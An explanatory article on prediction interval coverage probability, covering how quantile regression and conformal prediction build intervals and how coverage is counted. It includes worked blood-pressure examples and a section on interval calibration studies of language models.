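# Prediction interval coverage probability for conformal prediction, quantile regression and other methods without a known output distribution

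## Prediction intervals and how their coverage is counted

Prediction interval coverage probability (PICP) is the fraction of observations in a test set that fall inside the intervals a regression model gave for them. Analysts use PICP to check whether intervals meant to contain, say, 90% of future values do contain about 90% of them. The check needs only the interval's two bounds and the observed value, so it also works for methods that supply no probability distribution. Two such methods are quantile regression, which trains a model to predict chosen quantiles of the outcome directly, such as the values below which 5% and 95% of outcomes lie, and conformal prediction, which sets the width of the interval from the model's errors on held-out data.

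### What an interval adds to a single prediction

An ordinary regression model returns one number. If it predicts a gas temperature of 850 °C in a jet engine's turbine, an engineer cannot tell from that figure whether the next reading might be 855 °C or 900 °C. A prediction interval gives a lower and an upper bound meant to contain a future observation with a stated probability. If the upper bound comes near a critical limit, a prudent operator might bring an inspection forward, even though the predicted temperature is still safe (Barry-Straume, Son and colleagues, 2026, *Benchmarking Machine Learning Uncertainty Quantification Methodologies for Predicting Turbine Gas Temperature Degradation*).

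The width of an interval also matters to users. *A data-driven supervised machine learning approach to estimating global ambient air pollution* provides intervals with its estimates so that users can keep or discard each estimate according to the risk they accept. Someone assessing health effects may need a narrow interval, while a wider one can be enough for a local awareness campaign.

Most machine learning models do not produce prediction intervals, so an analyst has to add them. *A decoupled ensemble framework for real-time nowcasting of COVID-19 case numbers*, for example, assumes normally distributed errors, takes the model's forecast as the mean and estimates the standard deviation from recent errors. If that assumption is wrong, the interval may contain the true value more or less often than intended, which is one reason to count its coverage on later data.

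A prediction interval is easy to confuse with a confidence interval. A confidence interval concerns a parameter, such as the mean temperature of all engines under the same conditions. A prediction interval concerns one observation, such as the next temperature reading on one engine. Heskes, in *Practical confidence and prediction intervals*, separates the two with a short equation:

observation − prediction = (true mean − prediction) + noise

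The confidence interval covers only the term in brackets, the model's error about the mean. The prediction interval has to cover both that error and the noise, so it always contains the confidence interval. More data can shrink the error about the mean towards zero, but it doesn't reduce the noise. With data from enough engines, an analyst might know the mean temperature to within one degree while single readings still scatter by twenty. If the analyst then counted how many single readings fell inside the confidence interval, the coverage would be very low because that is the wrong interval for single readings.

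### Full distributions and bare intervals

Regression models express uncertainty in two main forms, both covered in *Evaluating the Quality of the Quantified Uncertainty for (Re)calibration* (Wibbeke, Rohjans and colleagues, 2026). Some models return a full predictive distribution, which gives a probability for every range of values. A mean and a standard deviation are enough to specify a Gaussian distribution, for example. Other models return only an interval, given as a lower and an upper bound with a stated probability that the true value lies between them.

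When a model outputs a full distribution, an analyst can check its coverage at any probability. The distribution's quantile function, F⁻¹, turns a probability into a value, so F⁻¹(0.95) is the value below which the model places 95% of its probability. In *The long road to calibrated prediction uncertainty in computational chemistry*, Pernot (2022) defines predictions as calibrated if, for every probability p between 0 and 1, the share of observations at or below F⁻¹(p) approaches p as the test set grows. The quantile function also gives a central interval for any p, running from F⁻¹((1 − p)/2) to F⁻¹((1 + p)/2). For p = 0.9, these endpoints are the 5th and 95th percentiles. Pernot can therefore draw intervals at 50%, 75% and 95% from a single set of predictions and count the coverage of each.

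A method that returns only a 95% interval allows only the last of those checks. One of Pernot's cases is a method by Bakowies and von Lilienfeld for computing zero-point energies, the vibrational energy that molecules keep even at absolute zero. The method came with only 95% uncertainties. On 99 test molecules, Pernot found a PICP of 0.92 with an uncertainty of about 0.03, which does not differ significantly from 0.95. This result does not show how many errors would have fallen inside a 50% interval.

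An analyst could assume a shape for the distribution and derive the intervals at other levels from it. Pernot prefers to avoid this in chemistry, where error distributions have no typical shape and mostly have heavier tails than a Gaussian. A failed check at 50% might then reflect the analyst's assumption rather than the method's interval. Without the assumption, coverage can be checked at only one level.

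### The count

For N test cases, let Lᵢ and Uᵢ be the lower and upper bounds for case i, and yᵢ the observed value. Then

PICP = (1/N) × (number of cases with Lᵢ ≤ yᵢ ≤ Uᵢ)

Papers often write the same thing with an indicator function, which equals 1 when the observation lies inside the interval and 0 when it does not. PICP is the average of these ones and zeros, so it lies between 0 and 1.

Suppose a model returns 90% intervals for systolic blood pressure, the higher of the two numbers in a blood pressure reading. The ten invented cases below show the bounds, the observed readings in millimetres of mercury (mmHg) and each patient's age.

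| Case | Age | Lower bound | Upper bound | Observed | Inside? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34 | 108 | 124 | 117 | 1 |
| 2 | 41 | 112 | 130 | 130 | 1 |
| 3 | 29 | 101 | 119 | 109 | 1 |
| 4 | 52 | 118 | 138 | 121 | 1 |
| 5 | 71 | 125 | 143 | 144 | 0 |
| 6 | 47 | 115 | 133 | 126 | 1 |
| 7 | 68 | 130 | 152 | 139 | 1 |
| 8 | 25 | 104 | 122 | 106 | 1 |
| 9 | 77 | 138 | 160 | 178 | 0 |
| 10 | 58 | 121 | 141 | 128 | 1 |

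Eight of the ten readings lie inside their intervals, so PICP is 0.8. The reading in case 2 equals the upper bound and counts as inside because the formula uses "at or below". Case 5 misses by 1 mmHg and case 9 by 18 mmHg, but each miss lowers PICP by the same 0.1.

The calculation does not use the point prediction. The formula in the April 2026 preprint by Wibbeke and colleagues has the predicted value where the observation belongs, although the text beside it describes the count correctly. As printed, the formula would give a PICP near 1 for almost any model, since predictions normally lie inside their own intervals.

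*A novel approach to parameter uncertainty analysis of hydrological models* (Shrestha, Kayastha and Solomatine, 2009) describes PICP as measuring the probability that an observation lies within its interval, and estimates that probability with the fraction above. In practice, people report the fraction itself as PICP, and it would differ somewhat on another test set. Dividing the fraction by the intended coverage gives a separate quantity, the coverage ratio, which can exceed 1.

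### Targets, misses and averages

A PICP of 0.8 is hard to interpret without the intervals' stated probability, which is called the target coverage or nominal level. Most authors write it as p or 1 − α. In the blood pressure example, the target is 90%, so α is 0.1. Shrestha and colleagues instead use α for the target itself.

The miss rate is 1 minus PICP. Here it is 0.2, twice the 0.1 that the target allows. For high targets, the miss rate is often easier to interpret. A fall in coverage from 99% to 98% looks trivial, but it doubles the number of observations outside their intervals.

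Intervals are overconfident if they cover less than the target, like the 90% intervals in the table whose coverage is 80%, and underconfident if they cover more, as when 90% intervals contain 990 of 1,000 readings. Both miss the target, though authors do not treat them quite alike. Wibbeke and colleagues want PICP to be very close to the target or marginally above it. Yong and Ong (2023), in *Uncertainty Quantification of the Virial Black Hole Mass with Conformal Prediction*, write that a higher PICP is better and also that it should be close to the target. A higher PICP can be better only while it stays close to the target, because an interval from 0 to 300 mmHg would contain practically every blood pressure reading and be useless to a doctor.

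PICP averages over the test cases, so it estimates marginal coverage, the probability of coverage averaged over all inputs. In the example, this is the probability that the interval for a patient picked at random from the population contains the reading. Conditional coverage is the probability of coverage for a given input or group of inputs, such as patients over 65. In the table, the intervals contain the readings of only one of the three patients over 65, but of all seven younger patients. Three patients are far too few to draw conclusions about that group, but they show how a PICP of 0.8 can combine very different rates. Good marginal coverage does not guarantee good coverage at each point, as Wibbeke and colleagues also warn.

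### Which data the count may use

A fair count needs observations that had no part in building the intervals. Methods that adjust their intervals after training usually divide the data three ways:

- The training set fits the model, for example with readings from 600 patients.
- The calibration set adjusts the intervals, for example by showing how large the fitted model's errors are on 200 further patients.
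- The test set serves only for the count, for example with a last 200 patients whose readings neither step has used.

Heskes gives an early measurement of how coverage falls when intervals are based on training errors instead of held-out errors. He trained 25 small neural networks on resampled versions of 50 synthetic data points, aimed for 68% coverage, and measured coverage on 1,000 test points. A simple procedure estimated the noise from the networks' errors on their own training points, and its intervals covered 58% of the test points. His own procedure used each network's errors on points left out of its training, and also allowed for uncertainty about the mean. Its intervals covered 65%. Heskes attributes the difference mainly to the use of left-out points. A model fits some of the noise in its training data, so its errors there underestimate the noise and the intervals are too narrow.

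The names of these sets differ from field to field. Yong and Ong, who estimate black hole masses from quasar spectra, used 9,766 spectra for training, 2,930 for validation and 1,256 for testing. They used the validation set to monitor the neural network during training. In hydrology, "calibration" commonly means fitting the model itself, and Shrestha and colleagues use the word this way for a year of hourly river data. A reader comparing coverage figures therefore has to check how each set was used rather than rely on its name.

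Even a clean split requires an assumption about how the held-out data relate to future cases. The usual assumption is exchangeability, meaning that the joint distribution of the data does not depend on their order. Readings from patients drawn at random from one clinic are exchangeable, but temperatures from one ageing engine are not, because wear raises them over time. An interval set using early temperatures could miss many of the later ones.

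Some prediction intervals take the order of the data into account. *Modeling freshwater inflow to a tropical estuary using stochastic and neural-network approaches* describes 95% intervals for monthly river flow, built by resampling past errors in blocks of twelve consecutive months. The blocks preserve short-term dependence and the yearly cycle, which resampling single months would have broken up. The intervals excluded errors from the validation period.

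Calculating PICP requires no assumption of this kind. For last year's readings, it only involves counting how many fell inside their intervals. The assumption is needed when using that result to predict similar coverage next year.

### Where the term comes from

Machine learning researchers were counting coverage on test data before they called it PICP. Heskes's 1997 paper reports the 58% and 65% without using that name. By 2000 the full name and the acronym were both in print, in *Confidence Estimation Methods for Neural Networks* by Papadopoulos, Edwards and Murray, which refers readers to a 1997 article by Hwang and Ding on prediction intervals for neural networks. Papadopoulos, Edwards and Murray compared three ways of estimating uncertainty, using intervals of two standard deviations on either side of the prediction and a nominal coverage of 95%. They reported coverage as the difference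 from 95%. For the bootstrap method, which retrains networks on resampled data, coverage was above 95% on every data set. They also noted that PICP takes no account of the local quality of the uncertainty estimate, so it does not show whether a model is most confident where it is most accurate.

Hydrologists were using the measure later in the same decade. In 2006 Shrestha and Solomatine grouped inputs with similar model errors, built an interval for each group from its errors, and tested the method on artificial and hydrologic data. Shrestha and colleagues gave the PICP formula in 2009 and cited the 2006 paper for it. The neural network paper is six years older than the 2006 paper, but this citation can make the term look as if it came from hydrology.

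Khosravi, Nahavandi and Creighton (2010) then extended this work in engineering with *Construction of optimal prediction intervals for load forecasting problems*, which built intervals for future electricity demand in place of single forecasts. Coverage had mostly been counted after training, but Khosravi, Nahavandi and colleagues (2011) used it during training to help determine the intervals. Their lower upper bound estimation method trains a neural network with two outputs, one for each bound, on an objective that combines interval width with coverage probability.

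That method is still in use. In 2026, Barry-Straume and colleagues compared five methods, including that one and the bootstrap, on turbine gas temperature and scored them all with the same PICP formula. They call 95% the most common target in engineering and say it balances confidence in the model against interval width, but they accept that safety margins or costs may justify 90% or 99%.

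## How quantile regression and conformal prediction build intervals

The lower upper bound network of Khosravi and colleagues learns its two bounds from an objective that includes coverage. Quantile regression also learns two bounds, but as quantiles of the outcome, which are the 5% and 95% quantiles for a 90% interval. Romano, Patterson and Candès (2019), in *Conformalized Quantile Regression*, value this approach because the interval's width can vary with the data. Patients whose pressure is hard to predict get wider intervals than the others.

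### The pinball loss

Ordinary regression estimates a mean by minimising squared errors. Quantile regression uses the pinball loss instead. For a quantile level t between 0 and 1, an observed value y and a predicted quantile q, the loss is

max[t(y − q), (t − 1)(y − q)]

The loss is t per unit of error when the observation lies above the prediction and 1 − t per unit when it lies below. At t = 0.95, a prediction 10 mmHg below the reading has a loss of 9.5, while a prediction 10 mmHg above it has a loss of only 0.5. Minimising the loss therefore raises the prediction until few readings lie above it.

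A short calculation gives the exact stopping point. Let F(q) be the probability that the outcome is at or below q. If q rises slightly, the loss falls at rate t for outcomes above q, which have probability 1 − F(q), and grows at rate 1 − t for outcomes below q, which have probability F(q). The derivative of the expected loss is therefore

−t(1 − F(q)) + (1 − t)F(q) = F(q) − t

The derivative equals zero when F(q) = t, which is the definition of the t-quantile. It is negative below that point and positive above it, so the point is a minimum. At t = 0.5 the loss is half the absolute error, and the minimum is at the median.

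In practice F is unknown, so training minimises the average loss over the training cases. By the same argument, a linear model with an intercept and plenty of data will have about a share t of the *training* cases at or below its fitted quantile. The share of new cases can differ. For certain models, under regularity conditions, coverage on new data approaches t as the training set grows, but no such result holds for every model at a given sample size. Romano and colleagues warn that the lack of a finite-sample guarantee can be disastrous, and in their experiments the intervals from neural networks sometimes had coverage far below the target.

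### Why quantile regression tends to under-cover

A poorly chosen model could explain such a shortfall, but Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Under-Coverage Bias in Uncertainty Estimation*, proved that it also occurs when the model is right. In their setting the outcome really is a linear function of Gaussian inputs plus independent noise, the fitted model is linear too, and there are more training cases than inputs. Let r be the number of inputs divided by the number of training cases. For t above 0.5 and small r, when both numbers are large, the fitted upper quantile covers approximately

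t − (t − 1/2)r

With ten training cases per input, r is 0.1 and a 90% quantile covers only about 86% of new cases. The formula is the same for every smooth noise distribution, and a symmetric result holds for lower quantiles.

The proof splits the error of the fitted quantile into two parts, one from the intercept and one from the slopes. Slope errors make the quantile too high for some patients and too low for others. This lowers average coverage because the distribution function flattens towards its tail, so an overestimate gains less coverage than an equally large underestimate loses. If readings are Gaussian around their mean with a standard deviation of 10 mmHg, the true 90% quantile is 12.8 mmHg above the mean. An estimate that is 5 mmHg too low for half of the patients and 5 mmHg too high for the other half covers 78.3% of readings in the first group and 96.3% in the second, which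 averages to 87.3% instead of 90%.

The intercept error can raise or lower coverage, depending on the noise. Bai and colleagues calculated the effects of the intercept and slope errors for small r and found that the terms involving the noise distribution cancel in the sum, leaving a coverage loss of (t − 1/2)r. By their formulas, with Gaussian noise, t = 0.9 and r = 0.1, the intercept error accounts for about 0.7 of the 4 percentage points lost and the slope errors for the other 3.3.

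The theorem concerns single quantiles, but Bai and colleagues expect two-sided intervals to behave similarly. Adding the misses at the two ends gives a rough estimate of the undercoverage. At r = 0.1, about 9.5% of cases would fall beyond each end of a 90% interval instead of 5%, so the interval would cover about 81%. For any target p, coverage would be about p(1 − r).

On real data, coverage depended heavily on the choice of model. Bai and colleagues fitted 90% quantiles to six public datasets. Linear models covered between 88.6% and 90.1% of the test cases, since most of the datasets had many cases per input. Neural networks 64 units wide covered between 76.5% and 88.8%, and networks 512 units wide covered between 63.1% and 87.7%. The lowest figure came from data on crime in US communities, with 100 inputs and 1,599 training cases. Training only the last layer of the wide network on those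 data raised coverage to 87.9%, which suggests that the network's capacity to fit its training data was the main problem. Bai and colleagues also proved that, in the extreme case of a linear model with more inputs than cases, training can produce a fit that passes through every training point. With symmetric noise, such a fit covers about 50% of new cases whatever the value of t.

Gibbs, Cherian and Candès (2025), in *Correcting the Coverage Bias of Quantile Regression*, simulated the bias with 300 training cases and a 90% quantile. Coverage matched the 90% target with one input but visibly missed it with 15 or 30. With 90 inputs, the miss rate was more than twice the intended 10%, consistent with the 22% from the formula above. They note that over-coverage is possible in theory but most settings lead to under-coverage.

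One remedy is to train at a level t higher than the one wanted. By Bai and colleagues' formula, a model with r = 0.1 would need t = 0.944 to cover 90%. Gibbs and colleagues choose the level from the data by leave-one-out validation, which checks whether a model fitted without a given case covers it. This normally takes one fit per case, but they found a way to get all the results with the computation of a single fit. In their simulations, the adjusted level restored coverage up to about r = 0.1. For larger r, even a level close to 1 covered too little, so they added a penalty on large coefficients. Another of their methods keeps t unchanged and adds a constant to the predicted quantile.

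### Split conformal prediction

Conformal prediction also corrects a model from its errors on cases left out of the fit, but it works with any regression model and comes with a guarantee for samples of any size. The most common version, split conformal prediction, has four steps:

1. Fit a model on the training set.
2. Give each of the n cases in the calibration set a score that measures the model's error. The simplest score is the absolute difference between the observed and the predicted value.
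3. Sort the scores from smallest to largest and take the one with rank k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉, where 1 − α is the target coverage and the brackets mean rounding up. Call this score Q.
4. For a new case, widen the prediction into an interval by going Q below it and Q above it.

With 200 calibration patients and a 90% target, (n + 1)(1 − α) is 180.9, which rounds up to k = 181. If the 181st smallest error is 17 mmHg, the interval for a patient with a predicted pressure of 125 mmHg is 108 to 142 mmHg.

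The rank k can exceed n when the calibration set is small. With eight cases and a 90% target, k = 9, but there are only eight scores, so only an infinitely wide interval would keep the guarantee. A finite interval requires at least 9 calibration cases for a 90% target, 19 for 95% and 99 for 99%.

The guarantee follows from an argument about ranks. The n calibration scores and the new case's score, which can't be computed until the outcome is known, form a set of n + 1 scores. The model was not trained on any of these n + 1 cases, so if the cases are exchangeable, their scores are too. If no two scores are equal, the new score is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to n + 1, so each rank has probability 1/(n + 1).

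The new outcome lies inside its interval exactly when its score is no larger than Q, the k-th smallest calibration score. That happens when the new score has rank k or lower among all n + 1 scores, which has probability k/(n + 1). Rounding up adds less than 1 to (n + 1)(1 − α), so

1 − α ≤ k/(n + 1) < 1 − α + 1/(n + 1)

In the example, the probability is 181/201, or 90.05%, and the upper bound is 90.5%. If some scores are equal, the lower bound still holds, because a new case whose score equals Q counts as inside the interval. The upper bound can fail, because many ties at Q may raise the probability above it.

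This proof holds even for a poor model. A model that predicted 120 mmHg for everyone would also reach 90% coverage, but with very wide intervals. The proof does require exchangeability and calibration cases that the model has not seen. If training cases were used instead, a new score would tend to rank near the top, as Heskes's experiment suggests. The guarantee is also marginal, meaning that it averages over patients and possible calibration sets, so the coverage obtained with any one set will differ somewhat from k/(n + 1).

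Split conformal prediction fits the model only once, but splitting the data leaves fewer cases for training. The original method, full conformal prediction, avoids the split by refitting the model with each possible value of the new outcome, which would take infinitely many fits if done exactly.

### Conformalized quantile regression

With absolute errors as scores, every interval has the same width, 2Q. The intervals are then too wide for patients with steady blood pressure and too narrow for those with erratic pressure, even if overall coverage is right. Romano and colleagues' method, conformalized quantile regression (CQR), starts from predicted quantiles and corrects them with a conformal step. In their simulation with uneven noise and a 90% target, plain split conformal prediction covered 91.4% with an average width of 2.91, while CQR covered 91.1% with an average width of 1.99.

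CQR fits a lower and an upper quantile on the training set and gives each calibration case the score

max(q_low − y, y − q_high)

The score is the distance from the observation to the nearest bound of the interval, with a positive sign if the observation lies outside the interval and a negative sign if it lies inside. The method then takes the score Q with rank k, as before, and the corrected interval runs from q_low − Q to q_high + Q. The same proof applies, because the new observation lies inside the corrected interval exactly when its score is at most Q.

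The nine invented calibration patients below have predicted intervals with a target coverage of 0.6826, the probability between the 0.1587 and 0.8413 quantiles. All patient values are in mmHg.

| Case | q_low | q_high | Observed y | q_low − y | y − q_high | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 112 | 128 | 120 | −8 | −8 | −8 |
| 2 | 118 | 132 | 129 | −11 | −3 | −3 |
| 3 | 105 | 119 | 106 | −1 | −13 | −1 |
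| 4 | 121 | 139 | 142 | −21 | 3 | 3 |
| 5 | 130 | 150 | 136 | −6 | −14 | −6 |
| 6 | 109 | 125 | 127 | −18 | 2 | 2 |
| 7 | 124 | 140 | 119 | 5 | −21 | 5 |
| 8 | 115 | 131 | 119 | −4 | −12 | −4 |
| 9 | 134 | 156 | 165 | −31 | 9 | 9 |

Only five of the nine readings (56%) lie inside their intervals, so the quantile model looks overconfident. The rank is 10 × 0.6826 = 6.826, rounded up to 7. The sorted scores are −8, −6, −4, −3, −1, 2, 3, 5 and 9, and the seventh is 3. CQR therefore moves every bound outwards by 3 mmHg. A new patient with predicted quantiles of 116 and 134 gets the interval from 113 to 137. The probability of coverage is 7/10, slightly above the target because with nine cases it can only change in steps of one tenth.

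The correction can also shrink the interval. If the same model had placed every bound 5 mmHg further out, eight of the nine readings would lie inside or on a bound, and all the scores would be 5 lower. The seventh-smallest score would be −2, so CQR would move each bound inwards by 2 mmHg. The new patient's predicted quantiles would be 111 and 139, and the corrected interval would again run from 113 to 137.

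Shrinking is useful because quantile models sometimes produce intervals that are too wide. Romano and colleagues found that this happened often with quantile regression forests, which average many decision trees, and occasionally with neural networks. In such cases, they mainly recommend tuning the underlying quantile levels by cross-validation on the training set, which preserves the coverage guarantee and can shorten the intervals.

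A negative correction can fail if an interval is very narrow. Moving both bounds of a 3 mmHg interval inwards by 2 mmHg puts the lower bound above the upper bound, which leaves the interval empty. *Rigorous uncertainty quantification of probabilistic AI weather forecasts with conformal prediction* (2026) describes forecasts where the 5% quantile, the 95% quantile and the true value were often all zero. The researchers decided not to reduce the coverage there because that would sometimes have meant issuing empty intervals.

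CQR controls the total number of misses but not how they divide between the two ends. Romano and colleagues offer a version that corrects each end separately, with its own scores and rank. In the example, each end has a target of 0.8413, and 10 × 0.8413 rounds up to 9, so each correction is the largest score for that end. The lower bounds move down by 5 and the upper bounds up by 9. The new patient's interval becomes 111 to 143, 32 mmHg wide instead of 24. The extra width comes from guaranteeing each end separately, and it would be smaller with more calibration cases.

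In 2019, Kivaranovic and colleagues published another method that combines quantile regression with conformal prediction. Sesia and Candès (2019) compared it with CQR in *A comparison of some conformal quantile regression methods*. They proved that both methods are efficient in large samples under additional assumptions, and CQR typically gave tighter intervals in their experiments.

### The same correction for Gaussian models

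The score needs two bounds, and it does not matter where they come from. A network that outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each patient supplies them directly, as μ − zσ and μ + zσ, where z is 1 for a target of 0.6827. The CQR score then simplifies to

|y − μ| − zσ

This score is the amount by which the error exceeds the predicted spread. As before, Q is the score with rank k, and the corrected interval is μ ± (zσ + Q).

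If Q is 3 mmHg, a patient with σ = 8 gets ±11 instead of ±8, and a patient with σ = 15 gets ±18 instead of ±15. The correction adds the same amount to both, so it widens the narrower interval by a larger proportion. Scoring each case by |y − μ|/σ instead makes the correction a multiplier. If the score with rank k were 1.3, the two patients would get ±10.4 and ±19.5. Both versions have the same marginal coverage guarantee, and the choice depends on whether the model's σ is wrong by a roughly constant amount or a roughly constant factor.

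The first patient's corrected interval of ±11 is meant to cover 68% of readings, but it no longer describes a Gaussian, so doubling it to ±22 does not give a 95% interval. To get one, the analyst has to start again from z = 2 and find a new Q for the 95% target.

### What "post-hoc" means

*A Systematic Evaluation of Uncertainty Quantification Techniques in Deep Learning* (Bench, Pfeffer and colleagues, 2025) compares eight techniques on photoplethysmography signals, the optical pulse recordings that smartwatches make. The paper classes conformal prediction as "post-hoc recalibration", an adjustment learned from held-out data after the model is trained. It classes quantile regression as "intrinsic" because the uncertainty comes from how the network is trained.

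A hospital that buys a blood pressure model can add intervals with conformal prediction using only the model's outputs and a few hundred reference readings. To use quantile regression, it would have to train at least part of the model with the pinball loss. CQR trains a model to predict quantiles and then adjusts them with conformal prediction. Bench and colleagues applied conformal prediction to a quantile regression network and to a network that outputs a Gaussian mean and variance.

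This section covers quantile regression and conformal prediction together because neither outputs a known distribution, not because they are post-hoc. Bench and colleagues also class temperature scaling as post-hoc recalibration, but it keeps the output type of the model it adjusts, so a Gaussian prediction stays Gaussian.

### Intervals stated by language models

A language model can also give an interval when asked for a lower and an upper bound. The bounds are not produced by minimizing a pinball loss for that interval or by using an explicit error model, so the natural check is to count how often the true values fall inside such intervals. The literature often calls these confidence or credible intervals, but the counting method is the same as for PICP.

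*LLMs are Overconfident* (Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues, October 2025) introduced FermiEval, a set of rough estimation questions such as how many pennies would cover Pennsylvania. The answers are powers of ten. Two larger studies followed in April 2026, each testing eleven models. *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (Hobor, Brcic and colleagues, 2026) asked for population statistics such as smoking rates and salaries. *QuantSightBench* (Qin and Andriushchenko, 2026) asked for forecasts of quantities such as the annual silver deficit and gave the models a search tool for older news articles.

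| Study | Questions | Target | Achieved coverage | After conformal correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epstein and colleagues | Orders of magnitude | 99% | About 65% on average | About 99% |
| Hobor and colleagues | Population statistics | 95% | 9% to 44% | Near 95% for most groups |
| Qin and Andriushchenko | Forecasts | 90% | 61.5% to 79.1% | – |

All three studies found intervals that were too narrow, but by how much depends heavily on the questions and the models, so the rows do not form a ranking. Qin and Andriushchenko left out conformal correction to test whether a model can produce calibrated intervals by itself.

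In FermiEval, raising the target coverage barely changed the actual coverage of GPT-4o-mini's intervals, which was 63% at a 90% target, 59% at 95% and 64% at 99%. Epstein and colleagues suggest that, for each answer, a language model treats a random slice of its own distribution as the whole. If the slice holds 65% of the probability, even an interval that spans the entire slice cannot cover more than 65%. This would explain why coverage stayed nearly flat, but they present it as an assumption and did not test it against other explanations.

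Their conformal correction uses the CQR score with the stated bounds in place of fitted quantiles. At the 99% target, it also improved the Winkler score, which adds interval width to a penalty for misses. The average score over three models fell by 59% in the results, although the abstract gives 54%. Since the bounds and answers are whole exponents, the correction moves each bound by whole powers of ten. Many scores tie, so the upper limit on coverage from the rank argument does not apply. The guarantee covers only questions like those in the calibration set, and a user's own questions may be quite different.

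The answers in the study by Hobor and colleagues range from proportions below 1 to values in the thousands, so a fixed correction would not have worked. The researchers divided each error by the width of the stated interval, which made the correction a multiplier, and centred the new interval on the model's point estimate. They calibrated separately for every combination of model, reasoning effort and dataset, using 30% of the answers. With 100 questions per dataset, each group has at most 30 calibration cases. With 30 cases and a 95% target, the rank is 30, so the largest score sets the width and one badly missed question can make every interval in the group very wide. Hobor and colleagues flag groups with fewer than 15 calibration cases as insufficient, but a finite 95% interval with a guarantee requires at least 19.

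More capable models tended to do better. In Hobor and colleagues' study, Claude Opus 4.5 had 42.6% coverage, against 9.5% for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. In Qin and Andriushchenko's forecasts, Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest coverage, and newer models generally did better than older ones from the same company. The evidence on longer reasoning is mixed. Hobor and colleagues found that it widened the intervals without significantly changing coverage. In Qin and Andriushchenko's tests, Claude Opus 4.5's coverage rose from 65.4% at low effort to 72.6% at high effort, while GPT-5.1 did best at medium effort.

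Coverage also varied with the size of the answer. Most models in Qin and Andriushchenko's study covered more than 80% of answers between 1 and 10, but less than 65% of those above 100,000. In *OpenEstimate* (2025), another benchmark of statistical estimates, the distributions that language models stated were often no better in accuracy and calibration than estimates from a handful of observations.

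In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) fixed the width of the interval and asked for the probability, rather than the reverse. Given a person's sex and minimum age, a model guessed the age at death and stated how likely the guess was to be within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. The true probabilities came from US life tables. Five reasoning models stated 53.5% on average against a true 54.2%, while six chat models stated 66.5% against 52.8%. For guesses within one year, the average over all the models was 34.2% against a true 9.6%. The models tended to be underconfident for wider ranges, so the close match for reasoning models partly reflects errors that cancel.

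Studies that examine each quantile separately show that the upper one can be too low or too high. *ForecastBench-Sim* (2026) reports that language models tended to set upper quantiles too low, both in a simulated strategy game and in forecasts of historical measles outbreaks. *Is Capability a Liability?* (2026) splits the pinball loss by quantile for series that grow fast and may then stop growing. More capable models raised their upper quantiles to follow growth that later stopped, while their 10% quantiles moved comparatively little. The standard CQR correction moves both ends of the interval even if only one is wrong, so correcting each end separately is better suited to such cases.

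## Why targets are set at one or two standard deviations

The language model studies used round targets of 90%, 95% and 99%, but Bench and colleagues used 68.26% and 95.44% for their blood pressure intervals. Apart from rounding, these are the probabilities that a Gaussian variable falls within one and two standard deviations of its mean. Such targets are called sigma-level targets, after σ, the usual symbol for the standard deviation.

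### From standard deviations to probabilities

Let Φ(k) be the probability that a Gaussian variable lies no more than k standard deviations above its mean. For k = 1 this is 0.8413, so 15.87% of the distribution lies above that point. A Gaussian is symmetric, so another 15.87% lies more than one standard deviation below the mean. Taking away both tails leaves

1 − 2(1 − Φ(k)) = 2Φ(k) − 1

| k | Lower quantile, 1 − Φ(k) | Upper quantile, Φ(k) | Coverage, 2Φ(k) − 1 | Expected misses |
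|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1587 | 0.8413 | 68.27% | 1 in 3.2 |
| 2 | 0.0228 | 0.9772 | 95.45% | 1 in 22 |
| 3 | 0.0013 | 0.9987 | 99.73% | 1 in 370 |

Bench and colleagues trained their quantile regression networks on the quantile pairs in the first two rows of the table. Their targets differ from the table's in the last digit because subtracting the rounded quantiles gives 0.8413 − 0.1587 = 0.6826 and 0.9772 − 0.0228 = 0.9544. In their largest test set, with 57,600 recordings, the difference amounts to five or six readings.

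Metrologists, who study measurement, round much more freely. Their main reference guide, the GUM, published by the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM, 2008), covers the case where a value is known only to have "about a two out of three chance" of lying in some interval. If the distribution is roughly Gaussian, the guide allows half the interval's width to be used as the standard deviation. For a probability of exactly 2/3, half the width is 0.967 standard deviations, but JCGM advises against using this factor because it would suggest more precision than the information supports.

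### A name for a level, or an assumption about shape

In quantile regression and conformal prediction, "one sigma" just means a probability of about 68%. Quantile regression estimates the 0.1587 and 0.8413 quantiles by minimising the pinball loss, whatever the shape of the distribution. Conformal prediction sets its interval using a rank that depends only on the target coverage and the number of calibration cases. Both methods would work the same way with a target of 70% instead of 68.27%.

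Other methods predict a mean and a standard deviation and take the interval from k standard deviations below the mean to k above it. With these methods, the 68.27% target for k = 1 comes from the Gaussian formula. If the errors follow a different distribution, coverage can differ from the target even when every predicted mean and standard deviation is correct.

If waits at a clinic follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 10 minutes, short waits are common, a few are very long, and the standard deviation is also 10 minutes. The interval between the 0.1587 and 0.8413 quantiles runs from 1.7 to 18.4 minutes and covers 68.26% of waits, while the mean plus or minus one standard deviation runs from 0 to 20 minutes and covers 86.5%.

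At two standard deviations, the same two methods have nearly equal coverage. The quantile interval runs from 0.2 to 37.8 minutes and covers 95.44% of waits. The other runs from −10 to 30 minutes and covers 95.0%, although it includes impossible negative waits and every wait it misses is longer than 30 minutes.

Bench and colleagues are not entirely consistent about which meaning they intend. In their overview of metrics, they define the levels as one and two sigma "of the assumed form of the predicted distribution", but in their appendix they state that PICP does not need an assumed form. The appendix is right for intervals produced directly by quantile regression or conformal prediction.

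Bench and colleagues do assume a Gaussian when they convert intervals into distributions, which they do to calculate other scores and to apply some recalibration methods. They take the midpoint of the interval as the mean and derive the standard deviation from the quantiles. For the waiting times, this would turn the one-sigma interval into a Gaussian with a mean of 10.1 minutes and a standard deviation of 8.3 minutes. Its two-sigma interval would end at 26.7 minutes and cover 93.1% of waits. In their own results, the uncertainties converted from two-sigma intervals were too small for large errors, and they suggest that the Gaussian assumption may not hold there.

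The conversion also explains why they report each plain quantile regression network only at the level it was trained for, but at both levels after temperature scaling. Temperature scaling adjusts a variance, so the second level comes from the Gaussian rather than from quantiles the network learned.

### Coverage when the errors are not Gaussian

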